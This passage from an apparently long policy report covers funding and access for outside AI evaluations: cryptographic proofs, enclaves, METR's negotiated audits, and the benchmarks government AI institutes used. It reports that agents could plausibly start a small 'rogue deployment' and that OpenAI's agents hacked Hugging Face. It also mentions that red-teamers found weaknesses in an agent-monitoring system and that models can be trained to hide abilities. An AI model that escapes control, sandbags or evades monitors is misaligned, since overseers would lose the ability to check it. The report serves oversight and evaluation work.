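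*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) puts the price of a proof for a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents. At that rate, proofs for a benchmark of 1,000 such requests would cost $64 and occupy one graphics processor for about 26 hours. Any AI company could afford that for a question-and-answer test, even if proofs for a larger model cost a hundred times as much. But the Sable system does not hide the weights completely. Solberg calculates that they would leak after about 20,000 proofs, and recommends the system for models whose weights are already public.

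Tests of AI agents are a much harder case. Solberg reports results for up to 16,384 tokens with Sable and 1,024 with FlashProve, while an agent that works for hours may read and write far more. An agent also uses websites and programs, and a proof about the model's calculation does not cover what they return. Open Philanthropy listed tools among its open questions in 2025, and neither Sable nor FlashProve resolves that question.

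The proof may also not describe the model a company runs. Companies normally run models in floating-point arithmetic, where rounding can vary slightly from one run to the next, but FlashProve and Sable both prove the behaviour of a version converted to whole numbers. In Solberg's tests, the converted Qwen2.5-32B gave the same most likely next token as the ordinary version 86.3% of the time. Conversion changed two other models' benchmark scores by at most 1.7 percentage points. An evaluator could probably accept that difference in a score, but it matters more to someone who wants proof that customers are getting the model that passed.

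Song's FlashProve-Next avoids the conversion by checking random samples of the calculation the company actually ran. Under its default settings, a company could skip almost half of the work and still pass. A stricter setting that limits cheating to a tenth of the work would take roughly 6.6 times the resources. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* takes sampling further by checking only values along a path through the network. Its proofs take 12 milliseconds to verify, but they expose some of the weights.

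Researchers have begun to apply similar methods to training. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proofs for models of up to 13 billion parameters, with proving times of 16 to 131 seconds for a 512-token sample. If these methods become practical for whole training runs, a developer might be able to prove a claim about how it trained a model without publishing its data.

Running a weak test in an enclave, or proving its result, doesn't make the test stronger. If a developer has trained its model to do badly on questions about weapons, the proof will only confirm the low score. An evaluator would want to fine-tune the model to uncover the hidden ability, and a proof about the original weights can't replace that. These methods are most useful when people agree on the right test and dispute only whether the developer ran it honestly.

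### Grants for access work

Open Philanthropy gave $615,000 over two years to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign for research led by Daniel Kang on zero-knowledge proofs for outside evaluations. Kang had already worked on zero-knowledge audits of image classifiers and simple recommender systems.

Much more went to enclaves, through OpenMined, an organisation that builds software for studying private data without copying it. Its first grant was $28,320 for research on privacy technology and AI safety. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenMined software for AI audits*, it then received $6 million to develop software that gives outside researchers and auditors access to advanced AI systems. Good Ventures lists another $10,943,400 over two years for work on secure enclaves and PySyft, OpenMined's main software, in evaluations of frontier models. The three grants total almost $17 million,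 about 28 times the Illinois award. That division seems reasonable, because enclaves can already run full-sized models and proofs still took a great deal of computation when Open Philanthropy made these grants, though it puts most of the money into the method that depends on trusting chip makers.

The field was short of applicants as well as money. A week before the 2025 deadline, an Open Philanthropy staff member published *Evals projects I’d like to see, and a call to apply* on the Effective Altruism Forum. Open Philanthropy had received many strong proposals for benchmarks, but the staff member still saw "lots of low-hanging fruit" in model access and the science of evaluation, and was most excited about access. The post asked for ways to confirm which model an evaluator is using, to let outsiders fine-tune a model they cannot copy, and to hide an evaluator's questions from the developer.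 It also asked for studies of evaluation by companies, governments and trusted third parties, and of how each might fail. The staff member wrote that "we don't yet know what we should be asking" of the companies.

Benchmark proposals were easier to attract, probably because a university group can build a benchmark with models that anyone can pay to use. A project on access needs experts in security or cryptography, and usually the cooperation of a company.

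Coefficient Giving has since supported the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which works on what access auditors should ask for. Former OpenAI policy chief Miles Brundage co-founded AVERI, which launched in January 2026. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* says it aims to make outside audits of frontier AI "effective and universal". AllMind's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* lists Coefficient Giving among the donors and says AVERI had raised $7.5 million in total. AVERI proposes four "AI Assurance Levels". According to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, an auditor needs more access to reach each higher level, so a company that grants only black-box access could not claim the strongest form of assurance.

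### Access by negotiation

Evaluators have so far gained their deepest access through agreements between people. From 16 February to 16 March 2026, METR assessed the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might escape their developers' control. Each company let METR test its most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI internally and how fast its models were improving. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it highly robust.

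No benchmark score could have supported that conclusion, because METR had to consider what the agents could do, whether they might try it and whether the company's safeguards would stop them. Whether safeguards work depends on a company's staff and procedures, which an enclave or a zero-knowledge proof of a model's answers would not cover.

The law firm Neal & Leroy advised METR on the agreements. METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report. The companies received a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it. Under some earlier arrangements, METR had needed a company's approval for the report itself.

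The terms also protected the companies by letting any of them withdraw silently before approving the release of its information. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left. A company that expected to look bad would have had the most reason to withdraw, so the published account may be too favourable.

Companies could remove or anonymise non-public facts about themselves. METR flagged this only if it judged the removal highly relevant to its conclusions, so some interesting details were removed without a note. METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships had also affected its judgement in smaller ways. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. One reader commented beneath METR's announcement that the evaluator needs the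 relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

METR's candour about these terms makes the report more credible, since readers can allow for the pressure. The terms also suggest a limit to what independent funding can achieve, because METR would find it very hard to do this work if the companies stopped giving it access, whoever paid for it.

METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face hack followed a similar pattern. The three investigators worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. According to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except what they noted in the text. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that their 91-page analysis appeared on the same day as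 OpenAI's own 37-page account. Readers could compare the two, which is better than having only the company's version.

Still, OpenAI had asked for the investigation, and six days is short for such a complex incident. METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In October 2026 a METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses. OpenAI was evidently willing to allow a longer and more adversarial test, but it also decided whether that test could happen.

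Philanthropy can't compel a company to grant access, but the research it pays for can make access harder to refuse. A company that would have to hand over its weights can refuse an audit on security grounds, and most people would find that reasonable. If a working enclave removes the need to hand over weights, the company needs a better reason to refuse. Funding for groups such as AVERI could also give evaluators a common list of demands, so that each one doesn't have to negotiate from scratch.

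This kind of pressure works best on companies that care about their reputation for safety. It has much less effect on a developer that would rather be criticised for secrecy than for what an evaluator might find. METR's agreements were voluntary and allowed withdrawal, and an enclave can be used only if the developer loads a model into it. To examine a model against its developer's wishes, an evaluator needs the backing of a government with the legal power to demand access.

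## Government AI safety institutes and privately funded evaluations

The first governments to test frontier AI models had no legal power to demand access to them, so their institutes relied on voluntary agreements with developers. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The United States created an institute of the same name after President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and standards.

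Britain and the United States both dropped "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025. In February, Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime rather than bias. In June, the United States renamed its body the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it the added job of assessing AI systems from rival countries. The American body has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

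A government institute can draw on people with secret knowledge, which a charity can't easily do. When the American institute tested OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read transcripts of the model's hacking attempts. They gave opinions on how realistic the tasks were and what the model might do in real attacks, according to the institute's joint report with its UK counterpart (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

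METR has also negotiated deep access, so the government institutes' agreements with developers are less of an advantage than they may seem. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the British institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, but point out that it depends on the companies' goodwill, much as a private evaluator does.

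### The 2024 tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The American institute began with tests built by others. It ran four public benchmarks on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it in October 2024. Open Philanthropy had paid for two of them, LAB-Bench and Cybench, through its 2023 call for proposals. Only the American institute ran these two, although Coefficient Giving describes them as part of both institutes' testing. The British institute used 47 hacking tasks, 32 of them private, and published no results on biology.

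A team at Stanford University built Cybench from 40 tasks used in four professional hacking competitions. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) records how long the first human team took to solve each task, from two minutes to almost 25 hours. These times show readers roughly how long a skilled team would need for the hardest task a model solved.

The American institute gave each model ten attempts at every task and up to 100 messages per attempt. It counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded, reasoning that a user who can easily check the answer can keep trying. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported that Claude solved 32.5% of the tasks by this measure and the best comparison model solved 35%, a difference of one task. In December, o1 solved 45%. The margin of error on that score was eight percentage points, but o1 solved every task that any comparison model did and three more,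 all in cryptography.

The scores also depended on how the testers set up the agent. In the Stanford team's own trials, no agent working without hints solved a task that had taken humans more than 11 minutes. The American institute got the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Stanford had also tested, to solve a task that had taken humans 75 minutes. The institute had built different agents, fixed bugs in some of the tasks and allowed ten attempts. A developer or regulator who relied on Stanford's result would have underestimated the model.

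LAB-Bench's questions are multiple-choice, and its developers had also tested human experts on them. The American institute ran five of the eight categories. Claude matched or beat the experts at reading tables and, with software tools, at interpreting DNA and protein sequences. It did worse than the experts on scientific figures, laboratory protocols and planning molecular cloning. o1 matched the experts only on tables and, when the testers took its most frequent answer from 20 tries, on cloning.

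In the test of o1, the institute also rewrote 200 of the sequence questions so that the model had to produce an answer instead of choosing one. Scores generally fell, which suggests that models had been getting some answers by elimination. Some of the new errors were tiny, such as giving a length as 380 instead of 379.

Both reports warned against treating the results as a sign that a model was safe or suitable for release. The institutes had access for only a short time and gave their early findings to the developers, who made the release decision.

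### How far models have outgrown both benchmarks

In roughly 16 months, models went from solving about a quarter of Cybench to solving all of the tasks Anthropic ran. The figures below are average success rates for a single attempt, which are lower than the ten-attempt score.

| Model | Release or test | Success rate | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | October 2024 | 26.5% of 40 tasks | American institute |
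| o1 | December 2024 | 34.5% of 40 tasks | American institute |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 89% of 35 tasks | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 100% of 35 tasks | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 100% of 35 tasks | Anthropic |

The later figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview. Anthropic left out five tasks that its systems could not easily run, but this hardly affects the comparison. Even if the 2024 Claude model had failed all five, its score would have risen only to about 30% without them. Anthropic now considers the benchmark saturated.

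Britain's AI Security Institute had harder tasks it could use. It reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on its expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Because even these tasks test one skill at a time, the institute also uses simulated networks where an attack takes dozens of connected steps.

Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) report in *LABBench2* that models have reached or passed human level in several LAB-Bench categories, including cloning, but still have difficulty retrieving information from biological databases. Their successor benchmark has more than 1,900 tasks. Models have to write their own answers to open-ended questions, a format the American institute had recommended in 2024. In some tasks they must first find the right paper, and in others they design a complete cloning procedure, which software then simulates to see whether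 it would work. Models' accuracy was 26 to 46 percentage points lower than on the original LAB-Bench.

Even the harder version only tests research on a computer, but making a weapon also takes laboratory work. The AI Security Institute has found models up to 90% better than human experts at helping people troubleshoot laboratory experiments. This is closer to the real danger, though a novice may still be unable to carry out good advice.

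Governments still rely on outsiders for some new tests. In October 2026 the data company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark of chemistry risks, through a partnership with CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Meta bought a 49% stake in Scale in 2025. A test supplier partly owned by an AI developer has a more direct conflict of interest than a philanthropic funder with its own views about which risks matter.

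### What Open Philanthropy took from the British institute

Inspect is the British institute's free software for running evaluations. It runs the agent and scores the outcome, so researchers don't have to write new code to do this for every benchmark. In its 2025 request for proposals, Open Philanthropy encouraged applicants to make their tasks compatible with Inspect. It also offered to fund additions to the software, such as more realistic test environments and conversions of good existing evaluations.

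The American institute had already adapted Cybench to Inspect for its 2024 tests, so it was running a benchmark funded by an American foundation on software written by the British government. Shared software makes it easier for one evaluator to repeat another's test, but a flaw in the software could distort many organisations' results at once, so some duplication is still worth funding.

Open Philanthropy took four of its open research questions from the British institute's list of priorities for academic collaboration. Two were how to give partial credit on long, complex tasks and whether further training can reliably bring out an ability that a model is hiding. The other two were how predictably performance on a task improves and whether evaluators can break a dangerous capability into parts and track each one.

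The staff also thanked seven outside reviewers for comments on drafts, noting that the reviewers did not necessarily endorse the final text. The acknowledgements do not list employers, but one reviewer, Geoffrey Irving, was a senior scientist at the British institute at the time. The exchange was small, but it shows a government body influencing what a private funder would pay for, whereas critics usually worry about private funders influencing government.

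### Public money and the movement of staff

Governments have also become customers and funders of independent evaluators. METR lists the British institute among its donors and earns a small part of its income from a contract to help the European AI Office with methods for assessing loss-of-control risks. METR does not publish either amount. The British institute also ran its own public call for evaluations and agent software, which Open Philanthropy cited as useful earlier work.

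In October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million (about $161 million) for the institute, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is more than six times what Open Philanthropy awarded in its 2023 benchmark call, although the institute must also pay for its own researchers and computing.

The best-known person to move from the evaluation field into government was Paul Christiano, founder of METR's parent organisation and Cotra's husband. He became the American institute's head of AI safety in 2024 and was there when it ran the two benchmarks that Cotra's programme had funded. There is no evidence that the marriage influenced the choice of benchmarks. Cybench was an obvious candidate, since Zhang and colleagues describe it as the first open-source collection of professional-level tasks of this kind. Still, the overlap is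 a good reason for public institutes to explain how they select their tests.

Open Philanthropy is not known to have made a direct grant to the British or American institute, or to have paid for staff placed there, though an outsider could easily miss such funding without a central database of grants. It did support the Horizon Institute for Public Service, whose general fellowship programme places technology specialists in Congress and federal agencies, but this was not a grant to the American institute.

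### Does private money shape public testing?

Besides arguing that governments move slowly, Berger has noted that the American and British institutes struggle to keep staff, as TNW reported.

In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House committee that it was hard to recruit testers who could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop. By November CAISSI was tiny, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its staff were also reporting informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about its political independence.

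Britain is a weaker example. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with attracting excellent technical staff despite paying less than companies do. This doesn't refute Berger, because it doesn't show that the institute can keep those staff, but together with the new budget it suggests that a determined government can build a capable testing body.

The difference in speed between philanthropy and government is also smaller than Berger's argument implies. The Stanford team published Cybench, which Open Philanthropy funded, nine months after the call for proposals opened, and the American institute was using it about two months later.

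Critics also worry that private donors might steer public science. On 14 December 2023, six leaders of the House Science Committee, from both parties, wrote to NIST about research grants planned for the new American institute. NIST staff had told the committee that the agency meant to fund two outside groups without any apparent competition. The lawmakers objected to the lack of transparency and warned that AI safety research often failed to provide evidence for its claims. *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), from the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, confirms the letter and its signatories.

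The letter did not name the groups. Two anonymous sources identified one as RAND, according to the press report *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*. RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year for work on AI and biosecurity, and its senior staff had contributed to Biden's executive order. NIST replied that it was exploring a competitive process, had made no decisions and maintained its scientific independence. RAND did not answer questions about the partnership.

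RAND's role also drew criticism in the Senate. A September 2024 letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) accused RAND of an "outsized role" in drafting the order. A RAND spokesperson had earlier described the work as initial recommendations on some provisions.

These letters do not show that Open Philanthropy bought influence over the institute. The grant under discussion would have gone from NIST to RAND, and the House lawmakers mainly objected to how NIST chose its partners. Open Philanthropy could more plausibly have gained influence through researchers it supported, who might help decide what the government tested.

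One anonymous critic in the press report dismissed people concerned with existential risk, saying "There's no benchmarks that they're using". Open Philanthropy had opened its call for benchmarks a month earlier, and within a year the American institute was using two of the resulting benchmarks. This was a good answer to the complaint about measurement, but it strengthened the worry about influence, because a foundation that has paid for several of the few good tests available can influence which tests a government runs without giving it any instructions.

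This influence was at least easy to see. Anyone could inspect the published tasks, and the American institute changed the software, repaired faults and reported the results in detail. The White House completed a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities in August 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*), but it had still not released the text the next month (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). That made the official framework harder for outsiders to judge than the privately funded tasks.

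The British institute keeps some tasks private alongside its public ones, which is a partial remedy. It can decide for itself which threats to test, and developers are less likely to have trained on the questions. But secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check the work, so a government that relies on private tests needs reviewers independent of both the developer and the testing team.

Jay Obernolte, one of the six lawmakers who signed the 2023 letter, later sponsored a bipartisan bill to establish the American centre permanently in law. A legal mandate would make the centre harder to abolish, but it would not necessarily protect it from political pressure or let it demand access to a model.

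### Powers to inspect and audit

The European Commission does have power over unwilling developers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). The EU's AI Act also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, so an organisation such as METR could examine a model without the developer's consent.

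That would remove a company's option to withdraw quietly, but the Commission would decide what to examine, and confidentiality rules might limit what the evaluator could publish. Philanthropic funding would still be useful for developing methods in advance, since an inspector with legal access to a model also needs a good test to run on it.

Illinois has chosen outside audits over government inspection. In July 2026 it became the first American state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (law firm Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The requirement should create steady demand for auditors, who now depend on donations and developers' invitations. If developers pay for the audits, as companies do in financial auditing, the auditors will have a reason to please them. METR, which refuses money from AI companies, could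 do these audits only if someone else paid.
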